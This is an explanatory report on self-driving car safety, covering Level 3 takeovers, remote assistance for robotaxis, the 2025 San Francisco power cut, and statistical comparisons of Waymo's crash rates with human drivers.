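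Ten seconds is slightly more than the average time that researchers recommend, and the automatic stop covers people who need longer. But at 60 km/h, 10 seconds of driving followed by a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 200 metres, at 110 km/h about 420 metres, and at 130 km/h about 520 metres. The car must either identify a problem that far ahead or handle it alone until the driver is ready. This is much easier in a traffic jam than on an open motorway.

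### Why carmakers withdrew Level 3

Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW left Level 3 out of the revised 7 Series because of weak demand but is still developing it. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, had said in March that demand was too low to make it profitable, according to S&P Global. The system did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG.

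Mercedes-Benz removed Drive Pilot from the new S-Class and the revised EQS. In November, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the system had been of limited practical use and said the company planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with cars arriving after 2030, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). In June, Georges Massing of Mercedes-Benz had told Dickmann (2026) that the company was not giving up on Level 3 and would release a faster version in the next few years. Either the plan changed over the summer or the company's managers disagree about it.

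Stellantis shelved its Level 3 system before launch because of cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). BYD and Volkswagen are testing Level 3 in China, so carmakers have not abandoned it everywhere.

The companies gave commercial reasons, and none said that its customers took over badly. But handovers did play a part, since S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the things that disappointed BMW's buyers. A car that keeps handing back control is safer than one that carries on regardless, but the interruptions make it harder for the driver to do other things, such as watch a film.

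### Whether to skip Level 3

The safety argument for skipping Level 3 is that it lets people stop watching the road and then depends on them to take over. The reply is that a long warning and an automatic stop remove most of that dependence. An example with invented numbers shows how a driver could sleep through the warning without much danger. Suppose a car issues a request every 100 miles, drivers miss 1 request in 100, and 1 automatic stop in 1,000 ends in a crash. Every million miles would then bring 10,000 requests, 100 automatic stops and 0.1 crashes. Even if drivers missed 1 request in 10, there would be only 1 crash per million miles, a quarter of the human rate.

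A driver who responds too hastily is a bigger danger. Someone who grabs the wheel and swerves without checking the mirror has taken over, so the automatic stop never begins. If 1 takeover in 1,000 went wrong like this, the same car would have about 10 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate. At 1 in 10,000, it would have about 1 crash per million miles. No experiment comes close to measuring rates that small. None of the 34 takeovers on the Volvo test track ended in a crash, but that result is compatible with a true crash rate as high as 1 in 12 takeovers.

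Engineers can reduce this risk by making takeover requests rarer or, as Wang and Zhou recommend, by having the car keep checking for a collision after the driver takes over. Neither measure fixes silent failures.

The reply seems good enough for slow traffic on divided motorways. The car needs to see only about 200 metres ahead, stopping in a traffic jam is not very dangerous, and there is little evidence that people fail at takeovers with 10 seconds' notice. The case for skipping Level 3 is stronger at 110 or 130 km/h. At those speeds the car must either foresee trouble more than 400 metres away or cope with it alone, and it must find a safe place to stop if the driver doesn't respond. A car that can do this reliably hardly needs a human fallback and is close to Level 4.

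## Cars with no driver to fall back on

A Level 4 car avoids bad takeovers by never needing one. Google settled on this design after trying the alternative on its own staff.

### Why Google gave up on driver assistance

In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who didn't work on the project. The employees drove to the motorway, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they must watch the road all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

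According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), everyone found the commute less tiring, and one woman now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But people did not keep their promise to pay attention. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Google considered features to keep drivers engaged, but knew of a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 500 metres in that time. Google decided to build cars that need no human intervention. In *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*, Urmson (2015) described the goal as a car that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving".

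The account gives no figures for how many employees took part or how often they looked away, and Google published it three years later, when it had a driverless car to promote. It also mentions another motive, to help people who can't drive. Still, the behaviour fits what researchers later filmed in the Boston area. The behaviour is evidence about attention rather than skill, since these commuters had driven to the motorway by hand that morning.

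A company whose finished cars will have no driver still needs people to supervise them during testing. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 essay, suggests that even professional supervisors may face a "valley of danger" like that of Car B, the hypothetical car that crashed more than a less reliable one because its driver had relaxed. Google put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one mainly to watch the software, partly because a colleague makes the job less boring. The company still has to get through this stage, but with a paid crew in a test fleet instead of with every customer.

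### What takes the driver's place

A driverless car needs backup systems that can take over at once. Waymo's cars have redundant computers, sensors and software, so that one breakdown should not leave the car unable to steer or stop. Redundancy protects better against broken parts than against software errors, because two computers running the same software may misread the same faded lane line.

If the car can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a lorry's request for help went unanswered, it would do something safe, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional, which is developing robotaxis, wrote that its cars come to a controlled stop if they lose their connection while someone is helping them.

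Driverless cars can't always stop in a good place. Waymo has built a tool for cars that have stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee could use it to prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training, but the company would have had no reason to build it if its cars could always reach the shoulder by themselves.

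Remote staff often have to get a stopped car moving again. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, but the car still decides how to steer and brake. In remote driving, the person operates the controls over a data link. If a delivery van blocks the lane and a cyclist is coming past, a remote assistant might suggest a path around the van, and the car would let the cyclist pass before following it. A remote driver would have to see the cyclist and brake.

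A slow connection is therefore much more dangerous in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels nearly 9 metres at 65 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for staff abroad. For a car waiting at a junction, these delays matter less than the seconds a person needs to look at the scene and answer.

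The companies' letters to Markey describe different limits on what their staff may do:

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the company disclosed about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | 12-hour shifts, day or night |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | About 60 days of training |
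| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Waymo | Advise, and prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | About 70 people on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines |

Tesla lets its staff control a car remotely so that they can move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it, but only when the car is stopped or barely moving. None of the companies in the table described staff driving cars remotely at normal speeds.

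### Whether inattention returns in the control room

A human backup in an office could have the same problem as one in the car. A person watching 40 screens on which almost nothing happened would have the task that Bainbridge called impossible. But Waymo says its staff don't watch the cars. When a car sends a question, the next available agent answers it and then waits for a question from another car.

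This removes much of the vigilance problem, because the agent knows to pay attention when a question arrives. It also helps with practice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars and provided 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. A situation that one car owner meets once in ten years could come up every week for a team that serves a whole fleet.

How much practice the agents get is unknown, because all seven companies Markey asked refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Rare tasks remain a weak point. For example, nobody at Waymo has had real practice with the 2 mph tool. Routine work also shrinks as the software improves. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. The remaining questions could well be harder on average, as Bainbridge would have expected.

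Agents can also become careless with their answers. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of the questions they send before an agent replies. An agent whose answers seldom matter has some of the same reasons to relax as the driver of a reliable car. No study in the companies' letters measures whether this happens, but one case shows the effect a wrong answer can have.

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but the Waymo car had stopped correctly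 and drove on only after the agent's wrong answer.

In the weeks after this incident, companies assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. This car had accepted it, perhaps because the agent supplied a false fact rather than an obviously unsafe path. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated pictures over a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so the licence explanation is unlikely. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

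Remote staff can also do little about errors the car doesn't detect, because the car doesn't ask for help and nobody is watching. They can help afterwards. When a Waymo car hit a schoolchild in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car had to brake by itself, but the NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### The San Francisco power cut

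A remote team can be small because cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's cars were in the affected area.

Traffic lights had begun to go dark by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they went through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

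At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and agents fell behind. Some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most areas.

Suppose all 829 cars that Waymo operated in the area at some point that day sent a question at once, and each answer took an agent 30 seconds. Even if the roughly 70 agents on duty worldwide did nothing else, they would need almost 6 minutes to clear the queue. On an ordinary day, the same agents might answer within seconds.

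Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights because it includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. But a stopped car can do harm before it drives away, and the count doesn't show which stops blocked something important.

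The city's records do show some of this. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city described three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of its fire department:

- At about 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
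- A Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire that crews were already fighting near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who phoned the company at 5:43 pm was still on hold ten minutes later.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. Stalled Waymo cars also blocked the city's buses and trams in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

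The city and Waymo disagree on some points. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic lights in the first hours of the power cut, though firefighters had already moved one by then. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city counted at least four. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, but said it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

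Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. That seems only partly right. Waymo could have suspended its service sooner, but its engineers had also designed the cars to wait for permission at junctions they could usually cross without it. Waymo has since added an alert for staff when the cars' questions about dark lights suddenly increase, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often.

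A stopped car is usually safe for the people inside it, but the risk to others depends on where it is and how many other cars have stopped nearby. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. The earlier calculations for cars that stop when they can't continue treated each stop as a separate event. That is reasonable when roadworks confuse one car, but not when a power cut stops many at once. The calculations also counted only crashes, so they left out other harms, such as delays to ambulances.

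The power cut shows that remote help can fail for hundreds of cars at once, when the city most needs clear roads. It does not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also jam junctions when the traffic lights are out. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile phone networks failed too, and warns of the danger hundreds of stalled robotaxis could pose in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that depends on remote help is poorly suited to those conditions, and should at least be able to clear the junction and park on its own.

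### If most people hardly ever drive

Even if driverless cars work well, people will probably go on driving some miles themselves for a long time. If they get worse at it, the extra crashes could in principle cancel the benefit. The total is a weighted average:

**total crash rate = automated share × automated rate + manual share × manual rate**

Suppose that human drivers start at 4.06 crashes per million miles, as in the earlier examples, and that automated cars cover 80% of all miles and have 2 crashes per million miles. The assumed rate for automated cars is more pessimistic than Waymo's record. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's cars had a police-reportable crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

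The automated miles then contribute 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the total. For the total to stay at 4.06, the manual miles must contribute the remaining 2.46. Since they are only a fifth of all miles, the manual rate would have to be 2.46 ÷ 0.2 = 12.3 crashes per million miles. People would have to crash about three times as often per mile as they do now before the roads became more dangerous than at the start.

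The margin depends heavily on the automated share:

| Automated share of miles (assumed) | Manual rate at which the total is back to 4.06 | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 6.1 | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 12.3 | 3.0 times |
| 95% | 43.2 | 10.6 times |

While automated cars are few, a small decline in manual driving is enough to cancel their safety benefit, but people still drive most miles by hand and get plenty of practice. Once people drive very little, their driving has to get far worse to outweigh the benefit. How much worse also depends on how safe the automated cars are. If automated cars crashed only 10% less often than people do today and covered 80% of miles, the benefit would disappear once the crash rate for manual driving reached 1.4 times today's rate.

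No one has measured how much worse drivers become after years of little practice, so a threefold increase can't be ruled out, but it seems unlikely at an 80% share. Somebody who travels 12,000 miles a year would still drive 2,400 of them, or 200 miles a month. And if people who drive ordinary cars every day account for most of the manual miles, those people lose no practice.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that all miles are alike. Automated cars may take the easy miles and leave snow, unmarked lanes and confusing roadworks to people. Suppose that today's rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles is an average of 3 on the easiest 80% of miles and 8.3 on the hardest 20%. If automation takes over exactly the easy miles, the break-even point is still 12.3. But people already crash at a rate of 8.3 on the miles they keep, so they would reach that point by getting only about 1.5 times worse,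 rather than 3 times. The smaller decline is much more plausible, especially for people who would then drive only in bad conditions.

Automation doesn't always start with the easiest driving. In the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A fair estimate has to compare human drivers and self-driving cars on the same kind of road.

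### When everyone has to drive at once

A faulty software update or a communications failure could also stop a whole fleet from driving itself on the same day, and people whose cars still had a steering wheel would have to drive. Many would be out of practice, and if the cause were a power cut or a storm, the roads would also be harder to drive on than usual.

Such a day would barely change the yearly average. Under the same assumed numbers, with people driving as well as they do now on the 20% of miles they keep, the overall rate is about 2.4 crashes per million miles. If people drove every mile on one day a year, and crashed three times as often as they do today, the yearly average would still round to 2.4. It would take about 61 such days a year to cancel the whole benefit.

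However, the harm would fall on one day. Crashes per mile would be about three times today's rate and about five times the rate people had become used to. Hospitals and ambulance crews can't spread the extra work over a year. During the San Francisco power cut, calls to the fire department were 58% above the daily average even without a wave of crashes.

Staying at home would prevent many of those crashes, and the city advised residents to do that in December. That advice works less well in an evacuation. When Waymo suspended its service, people could still find other transport, because robotaxis were a small part of the city's traffic. In a city where automated cars covered 80% of all miles, people would have far fewer alternatives.

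San Francisco has asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to rehearse those plans with local agencies. Waymo told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety issue that required new rules. The city has the better argument. Waymo fixed the fault it found, but the next event that stops a whole fleet will probably have a different cause, and it would be better to discover that cause in a rehearsal than during an earthquake.

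## Measuring a car against human drivers

The earlier calculations compared self-driving cars with a human benchmark of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated that figure for all drivers on streets other than motorways in four US urban areas between 2021 and 2024. Other drivers or streets would give a different figure, so a car can be safer than "the average human driver" by one benchmark and more dangerous by another.

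### Which drivers, and where

An average over all drivers, including impaired and distracted ones, is a suitable benchmark for estimating how crash numbers would change if automated cars replaced some of today's driving, because those drivers are on the road today. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than people do doesn't by itself make a car "safe", and that it is just as legitimate to compare the car with how well a person could drive.

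A sober driver who is watching the road is a higher standard. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said it wanted to match a "nominal safe driver" and rejected a comparison with drivers at their worst. Waymo now also tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk, even though police record how many drunk people crash.

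Suppose, using invented numbers, that impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and have 30% of the crashes. Everyone else would then have 0.70 × 4.06 ÷ 0.95 = 3.0 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for all drivers. A car with 3.5 crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average driver but more often than the average sober, attentive driver.

Drivers of new cars are another possible benchmark, since new cars have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a comparison of injury and property-damage claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, which the insurer Swiss Re made with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures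 imply that the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average, so using them as the benchmark makes the standard only moderately stricter.

Professional drivers in the same city might be the fairest comparison for a self-driving taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made this comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo says no public source yet gives both mileage and crashes across a range of severities for such drivers.

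The human crash rate used for comparison can depend more on which streets it covers than on which drivers it includes. Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area. The table compares this with three versions of the human rate there. The first comes from Teoh and colleagues, the second applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the first, and the third comes from Waymo.

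| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's 0.67 would be |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area, police reports only | 1.27 | 47% lower |
| Whole urban area, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.87 | 64% lower |
| Weighted towards the streets Waymo uses, corrected | 6.71 | 90% lower |

The urban area includes Oakland and other places around San Francisco, but Waymo's driving was concentrated in San Francisco itself, where people crash more often per mile. The last row is therefore closer to a like-for-like comparison, though it depends on Waymo's own weighting method. The first row is too harsh on Waymo because it compares every injury anyone alleged in a Waymo crash with only the injuries police recorded for human drivers.

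The human standard also changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, so a car with a steady rate of 1.15 would have gone from better than average to worse. If automation makes people worse at driving, the standard will become easier to meet. If the human rate rose from 4.06 crashes per million miles to 5, a car with a rate of 4.5 would count as safer than average, though it would crash more often than people do now. Regulators could prevent this by comparing cars with human drivers in a fixed year, so that carmakers don't benefit from a decline in driving skill that their own products caused.

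Sometimes the benchmark changes because of bad data. In Phoenix, the human crash rate appeared to rise from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles between 2023 and 2024, even though slightly fewer drivers crashed. The official estimate of miles driven had fallen by almost a fifth, and Teoh and colleagues suspect the drop was due to an error or a change in the state's reporting.

### The July 2026 study

Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025, the rules covered contacts so slight that an ordinary driver wouldn't have called the police, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. According to IIHS, human drivers don't report about half of their crashes, including a third of those that injure someone. Dividing each group's reported crashes by its mileage would therefore count minor contacts for automated cars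 but miss many of them for human drivers.

To get round this, Teoh and colleagues read the reports one by one. They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They removed 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. They also removed two that were described too briefly to judge, which left 736.

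For each of these, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. A crash that set off an airbag always counted. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't.

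They judged 80 of the 736 incidents reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, or 22% in total. To be cautious, they counted both groups. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

Over about 50 million miles in this period, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a range of 60% to 75% from chance variation alone. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 Waymo crashes. Another seven Waymo crashes had no record of whether anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries, and none of the human crashes with the same gap in their records did, the reduction would still be about 72%.

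The results differ a good deal between cities:

| Urban area | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

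We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure, because two crashes in 0.6 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million. The San Francisco result is more precise but still uncertain, since 25 crashes are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The human benchmark also fits worst in San Francisco, because it covers the whole urban area.

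Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, though this is based on only two crashes. They were rear-ended 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Crashes with cyclists were the only type that seemed more common than for human drivers, by 19%, but there were just three, so the true rate could be much lower or several times higher.

### How much depends on judgement

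The result depends heavily on which incidents are excluded. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents, and the researchers excluded 308 of those as too minor. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 they felt sure about would give 0.5. Neither would be a fair comparison. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate, however, only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308, or 45%.

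Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against notes in the reports about police involvement. Police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of those they judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. They took this to mean that they had probably counted too many crashes. That is doubtful, because they excluded so many. Across all companies, these percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. Applied to Waymo's driverless cars, the same percentages give about 83 crashes instead of 64, or 1.7 per million miles, which would be 59% below the human rate. This may overstate Waymo's rate, since police could be more likely to get involved when a robotaxi crashes.

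In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) ran a second check by having a language model sort the federal reports using written rules. On a comparable set of crashes, the model classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, or 61% below the human rate. The model's classifications are also imperfect, as they changed about 18% of the time when Jang edited the reports in ways that shouldn't have mattered.

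Both methods depend on descriptions that the companies wrote themselves. In 7.5% of the crashes where a separate field recorded an injury, Jang's model classified the crash as not reportable because the description never mentioned the injury. The wording can also affect who seems to have hit whom. Of 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, the model classified only 7 that way. We should therefore be careful with the finding that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 driverless crashes.

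The true reduction in crashes could well be nearer 60% than 68%. An error large enough to cancel it is very unlikely.

### Waymo's own figures

Researchers at Waymo avoid much of this problem by focusing on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are easier to identify in both company and police records. Their peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers.

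In September 2026 the company extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, driven up to the end of June:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

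The injury benchmark includes an upward correction because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. The airbag and serious-injury rows have no such correction, so they are probably slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer than average drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to about 3 instead of 58. A few more would change the percentage noticeably, and Waymo leaves a crash out of this row if it can't obtain the police report in time. Even with ten crashes, though, the rate would still be more than 80% below the benchmark.

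Injuries in rear-end crashes fell by 48%, much less than injuries in other crashes. This makes sense if most rear-end crashes involve other drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind, which its software can do little to prevent. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In another 24, someone ran into it from a different direction. Two involved no contact with the Waymo car, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. These counts again rely on Waymo's own descriptions, though it would be hard to misreport which car hit the other when the Waymo car was stopped at a red light.

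Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes is very close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found. The agreement is reassuring, but the two figures are not fully independent because both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

### What critics say about the comparison

Zipper (2026) collected doubts from several researchers in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in January, six months before the IIHS study. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told him that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crashes and their locations. The IIHS study has since answered part of the complaint, because an outside group did the counting, but nobody outside Waymo has checked the mileage. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require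 every company to report its mileage by month and place.

Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Teoh and colleagues dealt with the largest difference by leaving motorways out of the human figures. They couldn't adjust for speed on other roads, because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. This difference probably makes Waymo look better than it should on injuries and deaths, since faster crashes do more harm. It may not do so on the total number of crashes, because people crash more often per mile in dense parts of a city.

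Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the problem that an empty car has nobody in it to injure. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated cars and human drivers in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. That is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the safety record, but it doesn't address whether they exaggerate the reduction in injuries. Empty cars can count as a safety benefit because they mean fewer injuries per mile, but a passenger deciding whether to ride wants to know the risk in an occupied car.

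Koopman also argued that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major software update, because new software might be much worse than the old. Waymo says it tests each update thoroughly before release. Its cars drive enough miles to make a reset workable for measuring injuries. Understanding AI estimated that they were covering almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. At the usual rate, they would have about 20 injury crashes in two months, so a jump to 40 would stand out. Deaths are much rarer, so a reset would leave almost no data on them.

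The evidence is least satisfactory for companies other than Waymo. The IIHS researchers counted 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, and 10 for Zoox. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company because neither had published its mileage. Tesla removes the description of what happened from its public crash reports, according to Understanding AI. The Chinese service Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but China's government doesn't publish crash data. Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, and companies that publish less may well be less safe.

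Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates, which partly avoids the problem of missing mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars from all companies than for human drivers, and in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were far less often the car that hit the other from behind. But the mix of crashes would be the same if a company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every type, so this comparison can't show that any company's cars are safe.

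Crash rates leave out some failures. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, a driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo leaves this kind of crash out of its comparison because nobody touched its car, and police data don't count untouched human-driven cars either. That treats both kinds of car the same way, but it misses a kind of harm that a car prone to stopping in bad places could cause more often than people do. Smart Cities Dive notes that Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses and into flooded streets, errors that the crash rate doesn't include if nobody gets hit.

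### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are what most people care about most, and they are much harder to measure than injuries because they are so rare. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a car's rate is below r, we need enough miles that a car with rate r would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through them without a death. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so:

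**miles needed with no deaths = 2.996 ÷ death rate**

If human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is very close to the current US rate, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would almost have been enough if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash.

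This is the smallest number of miles that could show a car is safer than human drivers. If the car is only slightly safer, it will have deaths too, and telling two similar rates apart takes many more miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers at the rate above would have about 54 deaths, and a car that is 20% safer would have about 44. Counts of that size can easily vary by 6 or 7 by chance, so 5 billion miles would give only about a 50% probability of showing the difference with 95% confidence. For a car that is 50% safer, about 500 million miles would give the same probability.

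It would be even harder to confirm that a car is near-perfect. To show that its death rate is below one-hundredth of the human rate, the car would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death. At 15 million miles a month, that would take about 150 years.

Estimates of the required distance differ mainly because people have different improvements in mind. Zipper quotes the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which said in 2016 that it could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Koopman thinks about 2 billion miles would allow a clear comparison with Waymo. All these figures assume that the car stays the same throughout, but regular software updates change it.

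### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo car, and in each of them the car was empty.

In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco. A Waymo spokesperson told NBC Bay Area that the car pushed one of the vehicles it struck into the back of a Waymo car waiting at a traffic light. The crash killed one person and a dog in another vehicle. The reporter Bigad Shaban found from federal records that it was the first fatal crash in the US involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

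A motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car. The car was slowing to turn right and letting a pedestrian pass, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing (2025) reported that a second vehicle hit the fallen rider less than a second later and drove away.

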